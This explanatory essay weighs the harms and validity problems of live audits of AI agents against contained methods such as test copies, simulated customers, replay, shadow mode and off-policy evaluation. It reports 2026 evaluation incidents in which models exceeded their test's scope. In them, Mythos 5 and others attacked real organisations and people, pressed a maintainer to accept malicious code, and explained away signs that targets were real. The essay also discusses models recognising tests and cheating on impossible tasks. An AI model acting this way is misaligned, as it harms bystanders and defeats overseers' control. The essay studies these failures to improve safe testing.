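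The evidence for withdrawing it came partly from an experiment on Mythos 5. Anthropic took the outputs the model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps. So the model could recognise the signs of a real system but tended to explain them away in the middle of the task. Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the target as a real company in its reasoning, but then assumed that the company must be part of the exercise.

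A supplier's faulty test environment explains how the models in Anthropic's four incidents reached outsiders, but the models' recklessness helps explain what they did next. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the incidents were a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate failures by models. There is a good case for that, since all four came from one supplier's tests and Anthropic thinks that proper isolation would have prevented them. But a faulty environment doesn't explain why the internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on. (Even the research model may have been lucky, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.) Mythos 5 also targeted real people in the AISI evaluation, which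 had a different operator and deliberate internet access.

In July, Anthropic thought the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Its later tests were less encouraging. When researchers inserted a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. These were reruns of a single transcript in which the model was already misbehaving, so a clear instruction at the start of a test might work better. Still, a retailer shouldn't count on a line in the prompt to keep a refund agent away from real accounts.

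AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. It found that it had misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that there was no solution within the limits of the test. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because agents also chose such solutions in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Nobody was watching the tests closely enough to step in. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring rather than monitoring of the evaluation, and by then the agents had been active for three days. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so someone checking them would have had time to intervene. Irregular points out that such checking is difficult because a security test is full of activity that looks like an attack, most of it intended. The incidents also tended to begin late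 in a run, after hundreds of turns.

Someone has to be responsible for stopping a test as well as able to see it. AI Village's agents work in public, and anyone can follow them live, but Sage rarely intervenes because it wants to see what they do on their own, so the emails still went out. At Andon Market, people reviewed the dismissal before it took effect, but nobody seems to have been checking Luna's emails to the two doctors.

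Some of these tests had once been reasonably safe. AISI judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Binksmith gave a similar explanation for the Christmas emails, saying that the agents hadn't contacted many people until recently, but by then Sage had already published a post about the 300 emails to charities and journalists. A test that uses an invented company name can also become unsafe even if nobody changes it. Irregular notes that people register new domains all the time, so the invented company may have a real website by the next run.

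## Why does a harmful audit defeat its own purpose?

An audit that hurts people can fail even for someone who cares only about its finding. The harm may outweigh the benefit of the finding, and the test may alter what the auditor wanted to measure. Companies and communities may stop giving auditors access, and an auditor who has hurt someone has a reason to play down the harm. These arguments, about purpose, validity, access and standing, are independent, and some have much better support than others.

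### Purpose: harm counts against the result

The retailer audits its refund agent so that fewer customers lose money. An audit that costs customers more than it saves them defeats that purpose, however accurate its report is. The added-value formula already includes this comparison, but the harm is immediate, while customers benefit only if somebody acts on the finding. In the gift-card example, a live test cost customers about $120 and saved others about $19,000, assuming that the retailer fixed the flaw. If the chance of a fix were only 1 in 200, the expected saving would be $95, which is less than the test cost customers. An outside researcher who can't make the retailer fix anything should therefore expect less benefit from a live test than the retailer's own staff would.

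AISI describes its role as identifying potential risks before they reach the public. But its July evaluation itself exposed the public to a risk when an agent pressed a maintainer to approve malicious code.

The argument doesn't rule out harm that the finding outweighs, and it applies only to audits that aim to protect people. If a retailer is checking whether its agent pays out too much, and a shopper loses a valid refund in the process, the retailer has treated her badly but hasn't defeated the audit's purpose. A harmful audit can also produce a true finding. For example, an auditor who gets the agent to leak a real customer's address has shown that the agent leaks addresses.

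### Validity: a test can change what it measures

Suppose the retailer's auditors send 500 invented complaints about missing parcels in one day to the live agent, which normally handles about 1,700 conversations a day. If the agent passes 200 of the complaints to human staff, and each takes six minutes, the staff spend 20 hours on them. Real customers wait longer, and more of them give up. If the auditors are trying to measure how often customers give up, their figure will be too high because the audit lengthened the queue.

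The complaints can also distort the retailer's fraud model, which uses past claims to estimate how likely a new one is to be dishonest. Hundreds of claims from new accounts look like organised fraud. If the model starts blocking them, the agent may refuse refunds it would have granted earlier in the test, and the auditor may conclude that the agent is stricter than it is. If staff approve the claims to keep the test moving, the model may start accepting similar claims, which would help real fraudsters. Either effect can outlast the test, because deleting the test accounts doesn't reverse the changes to the model. A real customer with a new account might have her claim refused weeks later.

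Statisticians call it interference when what happens to one unit in a study changes the outcome for another. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) apply this idea to tests of agents in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*. They say that a score can count as the final result of a separate trial only if later events can't change the result (outcome finality) and earlier runs can't change the relevant conditions of later ones (cross-unit separation). An auditor who records a refund as paid when the chat closes doesn't have a final outcome if a fraud check can cancel the payment overnight. Waiting until morning fixes this, but the fraud model has still processed the claim, which could still affect later runs.

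Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated both problems on a small local service with no connection to the public internet. They replayed fixed actions, with no AI model making choices, and varied only when they scored the outcome and whether successive runs shared stored data. In each pair of runs, the first requested a change that took effect after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. When the runs shared data, the first run changed the second run's score in 150 of 200 pairs, including every pair with a delay. This happened in none of 200 pairs when each run had separate storage, or when the researchers let the change finish and then verified a reset. In another part of the experiment, all 200 changes eventually succeeded, but the researchers recorded only 50 successes when they scored each run as soon as it stopped.

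The researchers built the delays and the shared data into the system, so these numbers illustrate how the problem arises but don't measure how common it is. They also reviewed ten public test protocols, which more often documented resetting the environment, or deliberately keeping its state, than dealing with unfinished operations or showing that runs were separate.

Interference between runs can make a statistic meaningless without making it look wrong. If an agent handles 90% of refunds correctly and its attempts are independent, it will get eight in a row right about 43% of the time. If an early mistake makes the fraud model more likely to flag every later claim, the calculation still gives 43%, but that figure no longer describes the agent. When runs can't be separated, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend modelling the connection or counting connected runs as one unit. Under the second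 approach, the retailer's 500 complaints might yield only one observation for 20 hours of staff time. The AISI evaluation had the same problem because later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind.

Harm and bad measurement often have the same cause, which is contact with systems that other people use, but either can happen without the other. An audit that leaks one customer's address can still measure the agent accurately, and test accounts that share a database can distort the result even when no one is harmed. An auditor who wants to study how the agent copes with a flood of complaints needs the complaints to affect each other, but can create the flood in a copy of the system. The validity argument therefore applies to uncontrolled contact with live systems, not to harm as such. It should still persuade an auditor who doesn't care about bystanders, because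 that auditor also needs an undistorted result.

### Access: auditors can lose permission to test

When AISI discovered what its agents had done, it stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. On 1 October, more than two months later, it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. It had continued other testing in the meantime, and on 28 September it published results from simulations of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

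Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, and Reuters reported on 31 August that they had resumed. Along with the pause, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices, including cutting off internet access by default and monitoring each run as it happens, although the first three incidents took place in one partner's environments. According to OpenAI, Irregular also paused its evaluations after an OpenAI model reached a real website.

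Harm from one test can delay unrelated tests. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused many kinds of work on its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays, and that a significant number of workloads were still waiting in August. OpenAI also had to move safety and alignment research to secured environments, and it gave that work priority.

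These are weaker examples of the access argument than they seem, because AISI and Anthropic stopped their own tests. AISI did miss out on some new models in September, but the incident may not have been the cause. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also wrote that no organisation outside the US had received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it was released.

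AISI soon regained access. By 12 October it was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that in December AISI published a cyber test of an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers and governments have reasons to keep working with a national testing body even after it makes a serious mistake.

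University researchers have less to bargain with. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, sent deliberately flawed patches (proposed code changes) to the developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, to test whether reviewers would notice the flaws. They used invented names and didn't ask permission. In April 2021, after another member of the group submitted patches that reviewers considered worthless, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman barred the whole university from contributing. Most of the colleagues who lost access because of the experiment had nothing to do with it. Volunteers then rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university and found that 39 needed fixing. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

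Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The comments didn't disclose the use of AI, which broke the forum's rules, and in some of them the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards. The moderators complained to the university, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The team then decided not to publish. Its draft had reported that the AI's comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. That would be an important result, but without a published paper, other researchers had little to check or build on.

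Princeton and Radboud researchers emailed websites about privacy law, then deleted every response after website owners objected, so the time people spent answering produced no findings. The study may also have made it harder for real customers to make privacy requests, because an owner who has received one false enquiry has reason to doubt the next.

### Standing: the auditor becomes a party to the case

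People trust an auditor partly because it has no stake in what it finds, and harming someone during the audit gives it one. Suppose a test of the retailer's agent sends a real customer's address to a stranger. The auditor must now report how serious this flaw in the agent is, and the more serious it is, the worse the auditor's own conduct looks.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes a case in which this conflict may have mattered. In May 2026, during tests run by Irregular, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations. Google says the model stopped in all three cases and the organisations were notified. Google reportedly didn't disclose the incidents publicly at first because it judged that the companies had suffered no damage. The press reported them in September. Google may have been right about the damage, but it was judging the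 effects of a test on its own model. Raftari points out that participants wrote much of the public record of the 2026 incidents, so he doesn't claim forensic independence for his study.

Two parties can also disagree about the same incident in ways that suit each of them. AISI's investigation focused on why Mythos 5 attacked real people. Anthropic responded that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, as reported in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). This response draws attention to the monitoring AISI lacked. Both accounts may be accurate, but readers should consider who is giving them.

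The earlier studies follow a similar pattern. In December 2020 Wu and Lu apologised to the maintainers for wasting their time, but defended the experiment by saying that it had put no bugs into Linux. Their open letter of apology to the Linux community came only after the ban. The University of Zurich warned the lead researcher, but at first it told the moderators that the risks had been minimal and that stopping publication would be disproportionate. But Mayer, at Princeton, apologised without minimising what had happened, so auditors who have a reason to play down harm don't always do so.

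Some of the organisations involved in the 2026 incidents published facts that made them look worse. Anthropic reported a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and AISI acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled what happened. Only these organisations had the full transcripts, so investigators working without their help would have known far less. The argument about standing is therefore a reason to give an outsider the evidence to check a harmful auditor's findings, rather than a reason to dismiss them. Anthropic and AISI have started to allow such checks by involving METR.

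### Could a contained test have shown the same?

AISI replies that the incident revealed "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". Developers can now address the problem before they widely deploy more capable models. If the behaviour could only have been found through a live test, the burden on one maintainer and a few strangers might be justified.

Later experiments suggest that a contained test could have shown most of it. In October, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done up to the decision to attack, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. The Indian Express reports that AISI repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, but the model attacked as often as before. It would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry one out. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's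 Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Replays like these don't need a real maintainer as the target. And if telling the model that its target is real makes no difference, a test with a fictional target probably loses little realism, at least for this model.

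But these replays began from a transcript that a live test had produced. Reproducing a surprise is much easier than anticipating it. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that has no legitimate solution. Once testers had learned from the live incidents what to look for, simulation was enough to find it elsewhere. For example, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

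Anthropic has also produced similar behaviour entirely in simulation. Its researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that allowed it to cheat, then gave it tasks in which another AI model generated the response to every action. The trained model attacked simulated outside companies. Several publicly available Claude models behaved much better in the same simulations. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that behaves well in one simulated setting may still behave badly in others that nobody has thought to test.

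The maintainer's refusal showed how real people would respond, which a simulation with invented people could not have done. AISI had unintentionally repeated the Minnesota experiment, which tested whether human reviewers catch malicious patches, again without asking the reviewers. If that question is worth studying, researchers can recruit maintainers who agree to take part.

The Zurich study also had a less harmful alternative. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had already studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to it. OpenAI asked testers to rate how persuasive the replies were. Those ratings don't quite measure whether a reply would change the mind of the person who wrote the post, but collecting them didn't require anyone to argue with an AI posing as a rape survivor.

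Even if only a live test could have revealed what Mythos 5 would do, that would be a poor defence of AISI's decision to run it, because AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools, not to test whether they would deceive anyone. An unexpected discovery can be valuable without justifying the risk that led to it. A retailer that carelessly tests on real accounts is still careless if it happens to find a data leak. AISI had warned in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* in 2025 that evaluations without adequate safeguards could put critical systems at risk. After the incident, it decided that testers must justify internet access instead of having it by default.

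## How much can be learned without live users?

An auditor can learn most of what a customer-service agent says and does without involving live users, but much less about how customers react to it. Five methods can replace or shrink a live test: test accounts in a copy of the system, simulated customers, replay, shadow mode and off-policy evaluation. The later ones are closer to real use but rely on real people's data.

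### Test accounts in a copy of the system

The retailer sets up a copy of its shop with the same agent, policies and tools, but invented orders and a payment service that moves no money. The auditor opens test accounts there, places orders and complains about them. Because she invented the orders, she knows the right answer to each complaint. After each chat, she checks the database as well as the agent's reply to see whether the agent sent only one refund, for the right amount, to the right account.

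The copy doesn't have to be complete. Microsoft's *How to test agent experience changes without shipping them* (2026) describes an attempt to get a coding agent to use a particular upgrade tool by editing a documentation page that the agent read. A program intercepted the agent's requests and returned an edited page, leaving the public page unchanged. A tip recommending the tool had no effect in any run, but a warning that the agent's own plan would fail worked in all five. Another change, which no real reader saw, removed links to a rival guide and cut the agent's score on one measure from 34 out of 50 to 18. The retailer could intercept the agent's refund requests in the same way, record the amounts and send back realistic confirmations.

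Test accounts work best for questions with a definite right answer, as in the gift-card example. They also let the auditor run tests that would be hard to justify with real records, such as asking for another shopper's address in 20 different ways. If the agent reveals the address, nobody is harmed, because the shopper doesn't exist.

The main weakness of testing on a copy is that it differs from the original. Invented order histories tend to be tidy, while a real customer may have an order split into three parcels, a new surname and an earlier refund that failed halfway. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Rebuilding the exact state of every outside system can be infeasible, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to predict.

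Their solution was to have another AI model make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services raised this to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. They had tuned the simulation against this kind of judge, so a different judge might do better. A realistic response can also be wrong. If the simulated warehouse reports a plausible but incorrect stock level, the auditor may blame the agent for a sensible answer.

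If the copy is properly sealed, this method puts almost nobody at risk. But a made-up name can belong to someone real, as happened with Irregular's invented company, so the auditor should use only addresses she controls.

### Simulated customers

One auditor can hold perhaps 50 scripted conversations in an afternoon, while AI models playing customers can hold thousands. The auditor gives each model a goal, such as returning one of two jackets, and some facts about the order. The model then chats with the agent until the matter is settled, and a program compares the database the agent leaves behind with the correct one. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, contains 165 such tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

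Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested how well AI models stand in for human customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They recruited 451 adults through the research platform Prolific to role-play the customers in all 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 AI simulators using the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with some of the best models. A retailer that relied on the higher figure would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations but get about 36.

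The simulators were easier to deal with than people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, where a person might only say that she needed help with a return. People were more likely to get angry and blame the agent, while some simulators politely tried a different approach. However, the agent did worse with four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate people or users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions, not to greater realism.

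Simulated customers are also poor judges of service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by more than half the length of the scale. People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check. They thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and they considered a third of its passes unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both the customer and the check can be wrong, since a shopper may be happy with a refund that breaks company policy, and later audits have found mistakes in the benchmark itself. An auditor should therefore report the state of the database and the customer's opinion separately.

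*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examines which people simulated customers represent. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four retail tasks from a pool of 18, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers grouped the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. For American participants, the success rate differed from the simulated one by an average of 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of this gap may be chance, because the researchers grouped the tasks using only five simulated runs of each.

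The averages hid large differences between groups. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the study had only 22 AAVE speakers of that age. The simulators were also less accurate for AAVE speakers, with an average error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. A retailer that tested only with simulated customers could therefore fail to identify the customers its agent serves worst. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

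The choice of simulator also affects an agent's measured success rate. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same agent on all 115 retail tasks and measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A retailer comparing two versions of its agent should use the same simulator for both, because otherwise one version may score higher only because its simulated customer was easier to serve.

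Better simulators may eventually close the gap between simulated and real users, but this has been hard to do with instructions alone. In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about real people. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. More capable models are not reliably more realistic either. In earlier work cited by Seshadri and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that simulated shoppers' steps differed substantially from those of real people in online shopping sessions.

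Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. These people don't need to be live users. The participants in both studies had agreed to take part and had no orders of their own at stake, so a wrong refund cost them nothing. Recruited people with test accounts are a good substitute when simulated customers aren't realistic enough, although they will probably be more patient about a pretend $180 loss than a customer would be about a real one.

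### Replay

In a replay, the retailer runs the new version of its agent on recorded conversations without sending the answers to anyone. The recorded questions came from real customers, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what customers might ask.

Fin, a company that makes a customer-service agent, replays a few thousand past conversations through the current version and the proposed one before it tests a change on customers. People read a sample of the answers, and AI models then grade the rest. In 2024 the company tried giving its agent the full conversation instead of a summary. Grading showed that the agent made things up more often, even though the change had looked like an obvious improvement. For example, it claimed to have processed refunds when it had no way to do so. Fin blocked the release and spent about two months fixing the problem. The graders also need checking, because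 when people reviewed the ones that judge whether the agent follows instructions, they found them too harsh.

OpenAI has tried replay on a much larger scale. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they compared these forecasts with what the model did in real use. The paper presents replay as an addition to targeted evaluations and other safety checks.

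Replay was good at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. It got the direction right 84% of the time for types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half. In the 13 cases where the researchers could compare it with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, replay was right in 12 and the prompts in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, because many rates had barely moved.

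Replay also badly underestimated the rate of one behavior. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed the error more to differences between the replay system and the real one than to changes in what users asked. If the systems had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The retailer's replayed agent therefore needs the same settings and tools as the one that will serve customers, with the tools disconnected from real accounts.

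Replay becomes much less reliable when the new agent acts differently from the old one. Suppose the old agent asked a shopper for her order number and she gave it. If the new agent offers her a refund straight away, her recorded reply no longer makes sense. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this problem with two AI models working on programming tasks. One model finished a task, then the other took over from a reconstructed earlier point in it. After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps still matched the new model's situation. When the original model continued its own work, the figure was 27% for one model and 74% for the other, so chance explains some but not all of the mismatch.

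Gonuguntla also used the recordings to predict whether each switch would lead to a solved task. The predictions missed all three of the successes that happened and forecast two that didn't. Five cases are very few, and both models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own. Still, the reason for the failure applies to any agent that takes several steps. The safest approach is to replay one reply at a time, as Williams and colleagues did, and to accept that this can miss mistakes that build up over a conversation. (In early trials with chats, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts.)

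Replay also tends to miss rare failures. If a fault appears once in 20,000 conversations, replaying 3,000 of them has only about a 14% chance of revealing it. Replay can't reveal whether a customer would have accepted the new answer, because she never saw it.

Replaying recorded conversations still exposes the people in them, whose messages may mention an illness or a new address. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who had allowed their data to be used to improve the models, removed identifying details automatically and published only totals. A retailer can replace names and order numbers with invented ones, but an unusual story may still identify the person who told it. The agent must also have no working refund tool during the replay, or it could pay last month's refunds a second time.

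An outside auditor without access to a company's records can sometimes use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common, but they warn that public chats may not work as well for agents that use tools.

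### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the old and new versions of the agent both receive each current request, but only the old one answers. The retailer records what the new version would have said and which tools it would have used, without carrying out those actions. With about 1,700 conversations a day, it could collect answers from about 12,000 conversations in a week without any shopper noticing.

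Shadow mode's main advantage over replay is that it uses up-to-date information. If a courier goes on strike on Tuesday, the new version has to deal with that day's complaints and stock levels. Shadow mode also shows whether the new version can cope with the real system. Fin sometimes runs a change invisibly to check for errors and delays before any customer sees its effects.

In shadow mode, the customer sees only the old agent's replies. Once the two versions give different answers, her next message responds to the old agent's answer, and the new version has to reply to it as well. So shadow mode compares opening replies fairly, but later replies less well. It also can't show whether the customer would have been satisfied with the new version.

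The new version can use its tools to look up an order, but the retailer must intercept any attempt to change one, or both versions could refund the same parcel. Even lookups double the demand on the order system, which could slow service for everyone during a busy period. The new version also handles customers' personal details, possibly through a different supplier.

Shadow mode creates an obligation that replay usually doesn't, because it can produce evidence of a mistake while the retailer can still correct it. For example, the new version may correctly approve a $60 payment to a shopper just as the old version refuses it. Somebody should therefore check the disagreements quickly instead of saving them for a report at the end of the month.

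### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how customers would have responded to a new agent, using only records of what happened with an old one. The basic method, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) applies to language models, gives more weight to the recorded actions that the new agent would take more often:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × p_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

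Here n is the number of recorded conversations. In conversation i, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the action the old agent took, and rᵢ is the outcome. The fraction is the new agent's probability of taking that action divided by the old agent's.

Suppose the old agent responds to complaints about late parcels by offering a voucher 20% of the time and only apologising the other 80%. The new agent would offer a voucher 60% of the time. Each recorded voucher gets a weight of 60/20, or 3, because the new agent would offer vouchers three times as often. Each apology gets a weight of 40/80, or 0.5.

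Suppose the retailer has records of 1,000 complaints. Of the 200 customers who received a voucher, 160 were satisfied, as were 400 of the 800 who received only an apology, so the old agent satisfied 56% of customers. Without offering anyone an extra voucher, the retailer can estimate that the new agent would satisfy (160 × 3 + 400 × 0.5) / 1,000, or 68%.

The method works here because the old agent chose at random. If it had tended to save vouchers for the angriest customers, their satisfaction after a voucher would partly reflect how angry they already were. The retailer could correct for this only if it had recorded their anger and knew how anger affected the odds of getting a voucher. The old agent must also have taken every action that the new one might take. If it never refunded more than $100, no weighting can show how customers would respond to larger refunds.

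Long conversations cause a more serious problem because the weights multiply. If an agent makes ten choices, each with a weight of 3, the conversation gets a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The old agent would make all ten choices about once in 9.8 million conversations, so at 50,000 conversations a month, the retailer would wait about 16 years for such a conversation. If one did appear in a single month's records and the customer was satisfied, it alone would push the estimated satisfaction rate above 118%.

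Statisticians can control such weights by rescaling or capping them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* describes rescaling them to average one, which keeps the estimate within a sensible range, but that one conversation would still probably count for more than all the others combined. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) caps the weights at 50 in a study of an AI health coach. The study considers only which tool and style the coach chose in each turn, and makes no claim about long-term results. The cap affected at most 0.29% of the weights. In a long conversation, it would have a much larger effect, and would mostly reduce the influence of the conversations that best resemble the new agent's.

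Records of AI agents often lack the probabilities that the formula needs, so the health-coaching study estimated them from the coach's past behaviour. The problem is worse when the action is a written reply, because any particular sequence of 200 words is extremely unlikely. *OTROPE* (2026) notes that such small probabilities can make the weights highly unstable. Gonuguntla points out that the old agent may also have almost no chance of writing what the new one would write.

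Some researchers avoid the weights altogether. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the old agent's probabilities as unknown and uses past records to train a simulator that plays out conversations with the new agent. The evaluation then depends, again, on whether the simulator is realistic.

A retailer can make its records more useful by sorting replies into a few types, such as voucher, refund or apology, and having its agent choose among them at random, with known probabilities. But randomly choosing which shoppers get a voucher is itself a test on live users. Even off-policy evaluation of existing records uses customers' data, though less than replay does. It may need only a table of actions, outcomes and probabilities, not the text of complaints.

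### Can the agent tell that it is in a test?

All of these methods depend on the agent behaving in the test as it would with customers. It may not do so if it has evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. An agent might follow the refund policy carefully when it suspects an audit and less carefully otherwise.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated audits of general AI models and coding agents. In a typical audit, one AI model invents a situation, plays the user and makes up the tools' responses. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which some models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 17% to 21% of audits. Models may also notice a test without mentioning it, so researchers also use a stricter measure. They show a judge model an audit and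 a real conversation, and ask which is real. If the judge couldn't tell the difference, it would pick the audit as the real one half the time.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports 50 audits in which a coding agent faced an impossible test that might lead it to cheat. A judge comparing audits with real sessions mistook the audit for the real session in only 4.6% of comparisons. When the researchers supplied real system instructions, tool descriptions and code, the figure rose to 32.8%. The agent did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. That is reassuring, but it comes from one type of task and mainly one model.

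Realistic details helped much less when the situation itself was strange. In an audit where a model learned that it was about to be shut down and could prevent it, the judge was almost never fooled, even with real materials. After the scenario was rewritten, the judge was fooled 15% of the time, and adding the real materials raised this to 19.3%. Kissane and colleagues also found that their judge sometimes mistook real conversations for tests, especially harmful ones. An ordinary complaint about a parcel should therefore arouse less suspicion than a dramatic opportunity to steal money.

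More computing power can also make audits more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditing model draft several versions of each message, then had a copy of the model under test criticise the drafts and pick the most convincing one. This raised the share of comparisons in which the audit passed for real from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. However, the audits also strayed further from the situation the researchers wanted to test. Concerning behaviour became more common in three models and less common in GPT-5.5, but the improved audits also made different requests, so these results don't isolate the effect of the models' awareness of being tested.

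Audits that continue a real conversation have seemed more realistic than audits built from scratch. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 public coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had an AI auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. One scenario tested whether the agent would use a colleague's login, left in a nearby file, when its own failed. Judges picked these audits as more realistic than other real sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits built from scratch. In 900 audits, the agent never stated that it was being tested, and it voiced uncertainty in five. The realism comparison used only ten of the original sessions, so the close match between them and the audits may not hold everywhere.

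When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.12% of replayed ones as tests, close to the 5.38% for real ones and far below the figure of at least 98.9% for ordinary evaluations. A retailer worried that its agent will recognise a test can therefore start with its own recorded complaints and have a simulated customer continue them in a sealed copy of the shop. Because this uses real people's words, it is worth doing only when the agent would too easily recognise invented complaints as tests.

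### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the retailer needs to know and how much error it can tolerate. Simulated customers may be good enough for choosing between two versions of the agent, but not for promising a particular success rate. The table below lists the least harmful method that can usually answer each common question, assuming the agent's tools cannot access real accounts.

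| Audit question | Least harmful adequate method | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent apply the refund policy correctly, even in unusual cases? | Test accounts in a copy of the system | Problems that nobody thought to script |
| Can one customer get another's details? | Test accounts with invented records | Mistakes in the permissions on real records |
| Which of two versions completes more requests? | The same simulated customers for both, with a smaller check by recruited people | The exact success rate with real customers |
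| Does the agent serve people of different ages and dialects equally well? | Recruited people with test accounts | How people behave when their own money is at stake |
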